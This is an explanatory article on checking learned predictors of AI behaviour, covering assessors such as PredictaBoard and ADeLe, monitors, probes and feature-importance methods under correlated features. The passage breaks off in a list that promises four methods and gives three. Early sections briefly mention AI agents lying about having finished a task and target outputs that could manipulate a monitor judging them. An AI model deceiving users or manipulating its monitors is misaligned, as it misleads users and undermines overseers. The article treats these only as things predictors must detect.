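# Mechanistic checks on learned predictors of AI system behaviour

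## Learned predictors of AI behaviour and what a check on them can ask

A learned predictor of AI behaviour is a statistical model that estimates what another AI system will do in a given case, such as whether it will answer a question correctly, finish a task, or deceive its user. Developers train the predictor on records of the system's past behaviour. They can then use its forecasts to turn away requests that the system would probably get wrong, send them to a stronger system, or bring in a human. Learned predictors are appealing partly because people are poor at predicting AI behaviour. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which people did only marginally better than random guessing at predicting the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (a neural network that produces text).

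The target system is the one whose behaviour someone wants to predict. The learned predictor is a separate model that uses information about a case to forecast what the target will do. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes the target as a first-order system, which does the task, and the predictor as an external, second-order system, which estimates the target's scores.

When a predictor forecasts a failure, an analyst can ask which inputs led to the forecast. The usual answer is an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to a model's output. An attribution computed on the predictor explains the predictor's forecast, not the target system's behaviour. Suppose the predictor relies heavily on the length of the question. Length would get a high score whether it causes the target to fail or long questions just tend to concern harder subjects. A feature that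 predicts the behaviour because it varies with a cause is a correlated driver, whether or not it is also a cause itself. A mechanistic check tests the attribution against an account of how the target system produces its behaviour.

### What a predictor reads

Predictors differ most in the information they get. An assessor receives only the task, either as the wording of a question or as features computed from it. It can therefore give its forecast before the target runs, which saves money. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small language model screened questions meant for much larger models and caught almost half of the failures before the larger models ran.

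A monitor reads the transcript of a run, including the target's messages, any reasoning it wrote down and any commands it issued to other software. This is far richer evidence than a task description, and probably the only useful evidence for some behaviour, since a task description seldom reveals whether an agent will lie about having finished. But a monitor cannot score anything until the run has begun, and the text it scores comes from the system under suspicion. Pacchiardi and colleagues' benchmark excludes predictors that read the target's outputs, partly because that text could manipulate the model judging it.

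A probe is a model, usually a small classifier, that takes a neural network's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers train the probe on activations from cases whose outcome they already know. Because the probe is a separate model, it may pick up information that the network itself never uses. People readily mistake a probe for an explanation of the network because its inputs come from inside the network.

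Usage in the literature is looser than this. Pacchiardi and colleagues let an "assessor" use the activations that a prompt produces, provided it never sees the answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) went further and trained language models to estimate their own chance of answering a question correctly, so the target and the predictor shared a network. Even then, explaining how the network forms its estimate does not necessarily explain how it forms its answer.

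### Assessors, and how PredictaBoard scores them

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the assessor as a conditional probability estimator, and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. In symbols:

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

The letter π stands for a profile or description of the target system and μ for one task instance. R(π, μ) is the system's score on that instance, r is a possible value of the score, and the hat marks an estimate. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the assessor estimates a probability of correctness if the score is either right or wrong, and solves a regression problem if the score is continuous. The assessor is trained on the target's results on test items that the target did not see during its own training, because results on items it had already studied would make the target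 look better than it is.

The definition requires only a conditional probability, so any feature that varies with the score will help prediction, whatever the reason. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* describes an ideal case in which the assessor's only remaining error comes from randomness in the target. Even that assessor could rely entirely on correlates of success.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the standard measure of how well a predictor tells successes from failures. It is the probability that the predictor assigns a higher risk of failure to a randomly chosen case in which the target failed than to a randomly chosen case in which it succeeded. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the predictor ranks cases, so it does not show whether events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time.

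A second measure, the Brier score, does take account of that. If a(xᵢ) is the probability of success that the assessor gives for instance i, and vᵢ is 1 when the target succeeded and 0 when it failed, then over n instances

BS = (1/n) Σ (a(xᵢ) − vᵢ)²

and lower is better. Neither measure is enough to rank AI systems by how predictable they are. A language model that always fails is perfectly predictable, and a ranking by assessor quality alone would put it at the top.

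PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, avoids this by scoring a target and its assessor as a pair. The assessor rates how likely the target is to answer each question correctly. An evaluator then picks a threshold, discards the questions rated below it, and computes the target's accuracy on the rest. Varying the threshold traces an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of questions discarded. A user who accepts 5% errors looks for the lowest threshold at which the error rate drops to 5%. The share of questions still accepted at that threshold is the pair's predictably valid region. In the paper's illustration, System A answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132, while System B answers 50% correctly but its assessor has a better Brier score of 0.029. System B and its assessor do better at the error tolerances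 the illustration considers, because the assessor predicts B's mistakes well.

The benchmark contains question-by-question results for 38 openly available language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 5,761 from BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It also includes results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Assessors train on part of MMLU-Pro and are then tested on new questions from MMLU-Pro (in distribution) and on all of BIG-Bench-Hard (out of distribution). The second test gives some protection against accidental correlations, because a pattern found only in MMLU-Pro will probably fail on BIG-Bench-Hard, but it can't distinguish a correlation that happens to hold in both from a cause.

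### ADeLe: an assessor with readable inputs

Most assessors work from features that people cannot interpret, such as the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) replaces these features with ratings that people can understand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026.

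It starts with 18 scales of what a task demands, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, or modelling what other people think, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, and volume is how long a competent person would need to work through it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

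GPT-4o then applied the written rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people checked its ratings by rating a sample themselves and settling on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at 0.86 on average.

To measure an ability, the researchers run a target system on these items and take one scale at a time. At each level of the scale, they keep only the items on which no other demand exceeds that level and plot the target's success rate. They then fit an S-shaped curve through the points. The target's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Eighteen of these scores make up an ability profile, which does not depend on how other systems performed.

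Forecasting is a separate step that does not use the ability profile. For each target, the researchers train a random forest, a model that averages the votes of many decision trees, on the 19 ratings and the record of right and wrong answers. In the preprint, they compared it with a forest trained on word embeddings (numerical representations of the words in the question) and a Llama model fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the raw text. The table gives AUROC averaged over 15 target systems, all released before the spring of 2025, with more weight on the more accurate systems.

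| Predictor and its inputs | In distribution | New tasks | New benchmarks | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, all 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | Preprint, 2025 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, raw text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 | Preprint, 2025 |
| Forest, word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 | Preprint, 2025 |
| One forest for all 15 targets, 19 ratings plus the target's name | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 | *Nature*, 2026 |
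| Forest, six most important ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 | *Nature*, 2026 |
| Forest, without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 | *Nature*, 2026 |
| Forest, with only those three | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 | *Nature*, 2026 |

In distribution, the forest on 19 ratings and the fine-tuned Llama score almost the same, at 0.839 and 0.840. Attributions for the two would look very different, because the forest takes a short list of numbers as input and the Llama takes text. Both predictors have the same targets, but their accuracy alone gives no reason to think that either attribution describes those targets.

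On unfamiliar benchmarks the embedding forest's AUROC drops to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, and to 0.398 for GPT-4o. Wording that was associated with success in the training benchmarks must have been associated with failure in some of the others. The AUROC falls much less with the 19 ratings, which is good evidence that they track something more general than vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this smaller drop to thin coverage, since 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands without examples, and they expect more varied data to restore the accuracy. Another possibility, which would also lower the AUROC, is that the ratings are partly proxies for causes that no scale measures, and are worse proxies on some benchmarks than on others.

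Public accounts have made the results sound a little better than they are. Microsoft's *ADeLe* claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, and a researcher on the project, in AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, speaks of around 90%. The closest match in the published supplement is GPT-4o's in-distribution AUROC of 0.881, which is not an accuracy. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the items correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success for it would be 84.3% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. The preprint reports an AUROC for GPT-4o of 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks.

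ADeLe's explanations and forecasts also come from different methods. The preprint offers ADeLe as a route to causal explanation and gives the example of a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) that fails a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is too low. This hypothesis is testable, since the system should succeed if the second demand is lowered to 1. But the forest, which produces the headline figures, does not compare abilities with demands. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that does. It converts the difference aᵢ − dᵢ between ability and demand on each scale to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−(aᵢ − dᵢ)), then combines these probabilities and the chance of a lucky guess in a generalised mean that gives extra weight to the weakest scales. The best version reached an average AUROC of 0.757, so the comparison of abilities with demands is informative.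 The forest predicts better by using patterns that the formula leaves out, but its score does not show which of those patterns are causes.

### Confounders, interventions and mechanisms

When air pressure falls, a barometer's needle drops, and bad weather tends to follow. In a statistical model fitted to a ship's log to predict storms, the needle's position would rightly be among the most important inputs, even though moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm.

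Falling pressure is a confounder, a factor that influences both the feature (the needle) and the outcome (the storm) and so makes them vary together without one causing the other. Moving the needle by hand is an intervention, setting a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system runs as before. If the outcome stays the same, the variable was not a cause of it. The mechanism is the parts and steps through which a cause produces its effect. Here, air flows towards the region of low pressure, rises and cools, and its moisture condenses into cloud and rain.

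The barometer also shows why a mechanistic check matters to someone who only wants forecasts. When the barometer is carried up a mountain, the needle drops because the air is thinner, but no storm follows. The prediction worked at sea level because altitude stayed constant, and nobody could have learned that from the ship's log.

Benchmarks have their own confounders. A question that has circulated widely may be undemanding, and the target may also have memorised its answer. An assessor given only the low demand rating could attribute a success to easy reasoning when it came from memory. This is why ADeLe rates atypicality separately and treats it as a confounder of the other demands. This helps only as far as the atypicality ratings are accurate, and GPT-4o has to estimate how common a question is without information about any given target's training data. Task difficulty can mislead in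 the same way, since it affects both the outcome and much of what a predictor might measure.

### Three questions for a check

A check on a learned predictor can ask:

1. Which features does the predictor use?
2. Does changing the thing that a feature measures change the target's behaviour?
3. Through which internal steps does the change take effect?

Feature importance measures only how a predictor uses its inputs. Zhou and colleagues used permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the items and measures how much worse the predictor then performs. For predictors of OpenAI's models, the most important feature was "calibrating knowns and unknowns" (0.107), a rating of how much a task requires the solver to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, followed by unguessability (0.100). For the Llama models, the most important features were unguessability (0.128) and logical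 reasoning (0.111). For smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, logical reasoning was not among the ten most important features.

We can't conclude from these numbers that logical difficulty has little effect on the DeepSeek models. Demands for logical reasoning correlate closely with demands for abstraction, which ranked third for the same models, and a forest can get from one correlated feature the information it would otherwise take from another. A more basic problem is that shuffling the ratings changes the predictor's input but not the target's. The DeepSeek models had already answered the questions when the researchers shuffled the ratings, so the test measures how much the predictor relies on each rating.

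To learn whether a feature matters to the target, an experimenter has to change the task the target receives. Volume is one example. Zhou and colleagues point out that an exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten answers are right, is much harder than a single sum, although it calls for the same quantitative reasoning. Suppose a researcher writes 400 sets of ten additions and tosses a coin for each set to decide whether the target gets the sums in ten separate prompts or all in one. In both conditions, a set counts as a success only if every answer is correct. A target that makes independent errors on 5% of sums would therefore succeed on about 60% of sets (0.95 to the tenth power) in either condition.

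Suppose the separate prompts yield 60% and the combined prompts 40%. With about 200 sets in each condition, a gap of 20 points is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A confounder can't explain the gap either, because a coin flip decided which sets were combined, regardless of how hard the sums were or how often they had appeared online. Putting the sums into one prompt therefore lowered the target's success rate. Attribution on an assessor could not have established this, however accurate the assessor was.

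Randomised changes can also expose causes that a predictor misses. A language model sometimes answers two close phrasings of a question differently, and Zhou and colleagues note that such phrasings would typically get the same demand levels. Randomising the phrasing may therefore change the target's behaviour while all 19 inputs to the assessor stay the same, so the assessor can't predict the difference. Feature importance scores won't reveal the missing cause either, because they cover only the features included in the assessor.

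The coin toss does not show how the network produces the effect. The target in the imagined experiment may carry digits over from a neighbouring sum, keep track of its place less reliably as the prompt grows, or cut its working short when it has ten answers to give. Each of these would produce the same 20-point difference. Further experiments on the prompt can rule out some explanations. For example, if a single sum padded with irrelevant text causes no trouble, length alone is not the cause. But these experiments only compare inputs with outputs, and several internal processes can fit the same results. Which process is responsible matters when conditions change. If the target confuses neighbouring digits, wider spacing between the sums might fix the problem, and an assessor that had learned to expect failure from high volume would keep predicting failures that no longer occurred. Wider spacing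 would not help if the target cuts its working short.

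## What feature importance measures when features are correlated

Feature importance has several definitions, which usually give the same ranking when features are independent but can give completely different rankings when features are correlated. The inputs to a predictor of AI behaviour are normally correlated, as with ADeLe's ratings for logical reasoning and abstraction.

### Three definitions

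Permutation importance, the measure that Zhou and colleagues applied to ADeLe's forests, is the rise in a trained model's error when an analyst shuffles one column of the data. If L(y, f(x)) is the loss from predicting f(x) when the truth is y, then over N cases

PIⱼ = (1/N) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ*)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

where xᵢ* is case i with a shuffled value of feature j. The score is an answer to the question of how much this particular model's accuracy depends on having the right values in column j. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace the method to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests and put its popularity down to low cost. It works on any model and needs no retraining.

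Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) does need retraining. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature, and the method compares the full model with a second one that never had the feature. For squared error, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it as

LOCOⱼ = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

Here E is an average over the population, μ(X) is the best prediction of the outcome Y from all the features, and μ₋ⱼ(X) is the best prediction without feature j. LOCO measures how much accuracy would be lost if nobody had recorded feature j. Other features can make up for its absence.

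Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The features take the place of the players. An analyst reveals them to the model one at a time, notes how much each one changes the payoff, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive:

φⱼ = (1/d!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over all d! orders, S is the set of features that come before j in a given order, and v(S) is the payoff from knowing only the features in S. Most commonly, the payoff is the model's forecast for a single case, so the values show how far each feature moved that forecast from the average.

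The difficulty is v. A model with ten inputs can't run on three, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing it:

- observational (or conditional): v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The observational version fills in unknown features with values from cases that share the known features. If a question is known to be long, for example, this version assigns it the difficulty typical of long questions. The interventional version draws values from the whole population regardless of the known features, which breaks the link between length and difficulty. The observational version therefore measures how informative a feature's value is about the forecast, including any information it carries about other features, while the interventional version measures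 how the forecast responds when the feature's own input changes.

### Two worked examples

Let y = x1 and let x2 be an exact copy of x1, both with variance 1. The models x1, (x1 + x2)/2, and x2 all predict y perfectly, so they give the same output on every case that can occur. The table shows the rise in mean squared error when an analyst shuffles x1, x2, or both columns together in the same order.

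| Model | Shuffle x1 | Shuffle x2 | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 2 arises because the shuffled and original values are effectively independent draws, and the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. In the averaging model, shuffling the column moves the prediction by only half that difference, which divides the variance by 4 and gives 2/4 = 0.5. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear regression in general, the expected score is 2β² times the feature's variance, where β is its coefficient.

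Each score correctly describes its model's formula. But y equals x1 by construction, and an analyst who had only the third model would conclude that x1 did not matter. The analyst could not detect this mistake from predictive accuracy, because all three models predict y perfectly.

LOCO gives 0 to both features because either column can replace the other. This result is also correct but easy to misread as a finding that neither feature matters.

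In the second example, the model is f = x1, and x1 and x2 are standard Gaussian variables (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9. The case to explain has x1 = x2 = 1. The model outputs 1 for this case and 0 on average, so the two Shapley values must add up to the difference, which is 1.

For the interventional values, suppose only x2 is known. The analyst draws x1 from the whole population, where it averages 0, so v({2}) = 0. When x1 is known, the output is 1 whether or not x2 is known. The interventional value of x2 is therefore ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0, and that of x1 is 1.

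For the observational values, the analyst draws x1 from cases in which x2 = 1. In those cases x1 averages 0.9, so v({2}) = 0.9. The value of x2 is therefore ½[(0.9 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.45, even though the model never uses x2, and x1 gets the remaining 0.55.

The problem remains after averaging over a population. Verdinelli and Wasserman study a version of the Shapley value in which the payoff is predictive accuracy, and show that it is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models an analyst could build. In one of their cases, d features are perfectly correlated, and the outcome depends on all of them except the first, each with coefficient γ. LOCO gives the first feature 0, while its Shapley value can be large. They put this value at γ²d². With features of variance 1 it should be γ²(d − 1)²/d, because d identical features share an explained variance of γ²(d − 1)² equally,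 but this can still be large. They disagree with earlier papers that recommended Shapley values as a solution to the problem of correlated features.

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to divide LOCO by the share of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this recovers the squared coefficient, but if the feature is an exact copy of another, the result is zero divided by zero. They describe removing the influence of correlation more thoroughly as a Faustian bargain, because it requires estimating the outcome for combinations of features that rarely occur.

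### Shuffling makes the model extrapolate

Permutation importance also tests the model on those rare combinations. This causes no trouble in the first example because its models are exact formulas. But suppose a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data included no pregnant men, so the score partly measures how the model behaves where it has no data.

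They measured the effect in a simulation with a known answer. Ten features each ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and the outcome was

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Only x1 and x2 could be correlated. The researchers fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions to samples of 2,000 cases, then ranked the features by permutation importance. The first five features have equal coefficients, so they should tie, and they did for every type of model when all features were independent. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both of them above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regressions kept the right order, but the true relationship was a straight line, which let them extrapolate correctly.

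A smaller simulation shows where the extra importance comes from. In it, y is x1 plus a little noise, x2 is irrelevant, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. When x1 is plotted against x2, the data lie along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling spreads the points over the whole square. In a corner that had no data before shuffling, each tree of the forest predicts from cases near one end of the diagonal or the other. Which end it uses depends on where its splits fall, so the forest's prediction varies with x2 as well as x1, and x2 appears to matter. Neural networks go wrong in another way. A hundred networks trained on such data gave similar predictions near the diagonal but widely different ones in the corners.

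Hooker and Mentch repeated the first simulation with coefficients of 0.8 for x1 and x2. Larger samples removed the bias when the correlation was low, but at high correlations some bias remained even with 5,000 cases.

Hooker and Mentch recommend two kinds of remedy. The first, conditional permutation, replaces a feature's value with one drawn from cases whose other features are similar, so every combination stays realistic. This avoids retraining the model but requires a second model of how each feature depends on all the others. Hooker and Mentch could calculate that dependence exactly because they had generated the data, and they concede that this is very rarely possible. The second remedy is to drop or shuffle the column before training a new model, then compare the two models' errors. This requires at least one training run per feature, which takes little compute for a small random forest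 but a lot for a fine-tuned language model.

The remedies agreed with one another in the simulation, but they did not restore the tie. They lowered the importance of x1 and x2 as the correlation rose, because each feature could stand in for the other. For a linear model y = x1 with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, x2 leaves only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance of x1 unexplained. Conditional permutation therefore gives x1 an importance of 0.38, compared with 2 under ordinary permutation. Another drawback of refitting is that the new model may rely on different features from the one in use.

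The choice of importance measure can change what an analyst would report on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the standard permutation measure of a random forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and refitted the model. Nobody knows how important temperature really is in this dataset, so the example shows only that the methods disagree.

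### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which kind of Shapley value is right. Some object that observational values credit features the model never uses, like x2 in the second example. Others object that interventional values require running the model on impossible cases, which is the extrapolation problem again. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on what the analyst wants to know, because interventional values are true to the model and observational values are true to the data.

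They illustrate the difference with health records of 25,535 people. They used a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index an importance of exactly zero, while observational values gave it some importance and reduced the importance of the other features. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may reconstruct a sensitive feature from others after its developers have removed it.

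Two further experiments each favour one side. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set the top ten to the population average one after another, and tracked the predicted risk. It fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is close to true by definition, because in a logistic regression the interventional value of a feature is β(x − mean), which is exactly how much the log odds of default fall when the feature moves to its mean.

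The gene experiment is more informative. It used real gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and an artificial drug response. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so they knew which genes were causes. They then fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the others. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. When the lasso had kept a correlated gene instead of the causal one, the causal gene still had a nonzero observational value. Much of the difference came from the lasso, because an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, also did better with interventional values.

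Neither interventional nor observational values show what causes the predicted outcome, despite the name "interventional". The do-operator in the interventional formula changes only the number given to the predictor, not the thing that number describes. If a storm predictor's only input were a barometer reading, interventional values would give the needle all the credit, although the needle doesn't cause storms. Observational values would give some of the credit to anything else that varied with the needle, including air pressure and possibly the behaviour of nearby seagulls.

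Verdinelli and Wasserman separate three things an importance score might describe: a feature's role in the process that generates the data, its role in one fitted model, and how the outcome would have changed if the feature had been different. Only the last is causal, and none of the methods above measures it. Chen and colleagues could count true causes in the gene experiment only because they had written the equation for the response.

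### Equally accurate models and the impossibility theorem

The three models in the first example are a tidy case of the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict equally well but use the features differently. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give incompatible accounts of one crime. In practice the models are not identical. They are just close enough in accuracy that the data can't separate them, and a different random seed may be enough to turn one into another. (The same difficulty comes up inside neural networks, where rival circuits, or subsets of components, can fit a behaviour equally well.)

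*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, formalises the effect as a theorem. In its notation, φⱼ(f) is the importance of feature j in model f. Its premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j is more important than k in some model f and less important than k in another model f′. The paper then defines three conditions on a ranking.

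A ranking is faithful to a model f if it puts feature j above feature k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f). Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know what a deployed predictor relies on. A ranking is stable if it applies unchanged to every model, which matters for general claims, such as that reasoning demands predict failure better than length does. A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features. Completeness is harder to justify, because there is seldom a need to decide which of two nearly identical features comes first.

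According to the theorem, no ranking can meet all three conditions. The proof starts from completeness, which requires the ranking to put one of the pair first, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for f′. But k is more important than j in f′, so faithfulness requires the opposite order.

The proof is valid if no ranking may place two features each above the other, which Caraker and colleagues assume in a footnote. It also proves more than they claim, because it does not need completeness. Faithfulness to f requires j above k, faithfulness to f′ requires k above j, and stability requires one ranking for both, so faithfulness and stability already conflict. Their slogan that one can pick any two of the three properties is therefore wrong for the definitions as written. In particular, a stable ranking with ties is not faithful, because it ranks j and k equally where f puts j first.

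A weaker definition of faithfulness fixes this problem by allowing a ranking to tie two features but never to put k above j when j is more important in the model. Any two of the three conditions can then hold together, but not all three. Caraker and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. This is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but Lean can't check whether the definitions match the informal statement of the result.

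Most of the theorem's substance is in its assumption of the Rashomon property, which Caraker and colleagues argue is inevitable whenever features are correlated and training involves some randomness. That claim is too strong, because their argument requires that swapping j and k leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and correlated features often have quite different effects. They also acknowledge that one step, the claim that two importances almost never come out exactly equal, is informal.

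### When the theorem does not bite

The preprint lists three ways to avoid the problem: uncorrelated features, a training procedure that always produces the same model, and an algorithm with built-in preferences among features. The first helps less than it seems to, because two independent features with identical effects would still swap places in the importance ranking by chance from one training run to the next. Correlation allows swaps between features whose effects are further apart.

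XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles of decision trees, gives the same feature ranking every time it is trained on the same data if the analyst switches off its random sampling. But when Caraker and colleagues did that and trained on different random subsets of the data, correlated features again swapped places in the ranking.

Correlated features can still have a stable ranking if their effects clearly differ, and this is the exception that matters most in practice. In the preprint's simulations, two features with a correlation of 0.7 stopped swapping ranks once their coefficients differed by 0.2. With a correlation of 0.99, they still swapped in 48% of comparisons when the coefficients differed by 1.0. The exact thresholds are unreliable, since for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the swap rate is 48% in one table and zero in another. But the general pattern also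 appears in real data. Among 32,581 LendingClub loans, the most correlated pair of features had a correlation of 0.86, and no correlated pair had an unstable ranking, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common instability is. They trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each dataset, computed Shapley values, and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

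In the introduction to the preprint, Caraker and colleagues describe this as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets. The survey did not test that, because it counted a dataset as unstable if it had even one unstable pair, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. A dataset with hundreds of pairs is therefore more likely to be counted. They also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is just 10%. But the test can also overcount. By their own figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, it would be misclassified about four times in five. The survey results still make it very likely that some part of a typical ranking would change on retraining, especially with many features.

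### Averaging over models

DASH, the preprint's remedy, allows ties between features instead of ranking every pair. It trains many models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's Shapley values across them. For each pair of features, the analyst then divides the average difference in size by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the two features count as tied.

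Averaging 25 models reduced swaps between correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7% in one simulation with a correlation of 0.9. Caraker and colleagues elsewhere claim a rate below 1%, but the number of models needed can vary a lot. In a medical dataset, two measurements of breast tumour cells, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped in 44.8% of comparisons between single models and in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25. The reported rate for averages of 50 is zero, but this probably means little because there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average would have contained the same ones. The preprint's formula gives a requirement of about 120 models for this pair.

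A tie from this procedure means that the models trained so far did not separate the two features. It does not show that the features matter equally. The average also describes the training procedure, but a company that screens requests with a predictor uses one particular model. If that model relies on x2 alone, an average that gives x1 and x2 equal importance will mislead anyone trying to debug it. Caraker and colleagues accept this and suggest reporting the single model's values alongside the average, with a warning that retraining may change those values.

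### What importance scores can still do

Some uses of feature importance are unaffected because they concern only the predictor and make no causal claim. One is catching leaked labels, where an input gives away the answer. For example, the training data for an assessor might include a field that the logging software fills in only after a run has failed. The assessor will look very accurate in testing but be useless before a run, when the field is empty. Permutation importance will probably rank the field first, so an engineer can spot it and remove it.

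However, a low score does not prove that the data are free of leaks. If ten columns carry the same leaked answer and the model averages them, the rule for linear models gives each column a score of 0.02, whereas a single column carrying the answer alone would score 2. LOCO would give each of the ten columns a score of zero.

Scores for groups of features are also more stable than scores for individual features. In the first example, the scores for x1 and x2 each vary across the three models, but shuffling both columns together gives a score of exactly 2 for every model. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable diagnostic they know is to remove or shuffle correlated features together and then refit the model. Caraker and colleagues likewise advise reporting one total for a correlated group and describing its members as interchangeable. The analyst still has to decide which features belong in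 each group, and a group can be important to a predictor without containing any cause of the behaviour.

Importance scores can also suggest what to test. Chen and colleagues prefer observational values for this purpose when choosing genes to study further. Spreading credit over correlated features leads researchers to run experiments on some that have no effect. Giving all the credit to one feature from a group is worse when that feature is the wrong one, because the real cause then gets a score near zero and nobody tests it.

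## How systems with known equations are used to test attributions

Earth scientists, like Chen and colleagues in their gene experiment, test attributions on systems whose equations they know. They train a predictor on data from such a system, calculate from the equations how much each input should matter, and compare this reference explanation with the predictor's attributions.

The reference has to come from the equations alone. If researchers calculated it from the trained predictor, any error the predictor had learned would appear in both the attribution and the reference, and the two would match. When an attribution differs from an independent reference, either the attribution method misdescribes the predictor or the predictor has learned something false about the system.

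### A benchmark with known contributions

The simplest system for this purpose is a sum. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built one that imitates a climate forecast. Its inputs are sea surface temperatures in 458 cells of a world map, each expressed as a deviation from the seasonal norm. Its output stands for the climate of some region:

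y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a randomly generated line with five bends. It passes through zero, so a cell at its normal temperature contributes nothing. Because the terms are added together, the contribution of cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ) by construction. (Interpretability researchers do something similar when they build networks with known circuits.) The system is artificial, but the correlations between cells come from real ocean records.

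The researchers generated a million maps and trained a neural network on 900,000 of them. On the rest, the network explained just over 99% of the variance in y (an R² of 0.99), compared with 65% for a linear regression. They then applied several attribution methods to the network and correlated each estimated map of contributions with the true map. Four methods reached an average correlation of about 0.8:

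- Input × gradient multiplies an input's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that input.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline case to the actual case, then multiplies it by the input's distance from the baseline.
- Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the change in the output.
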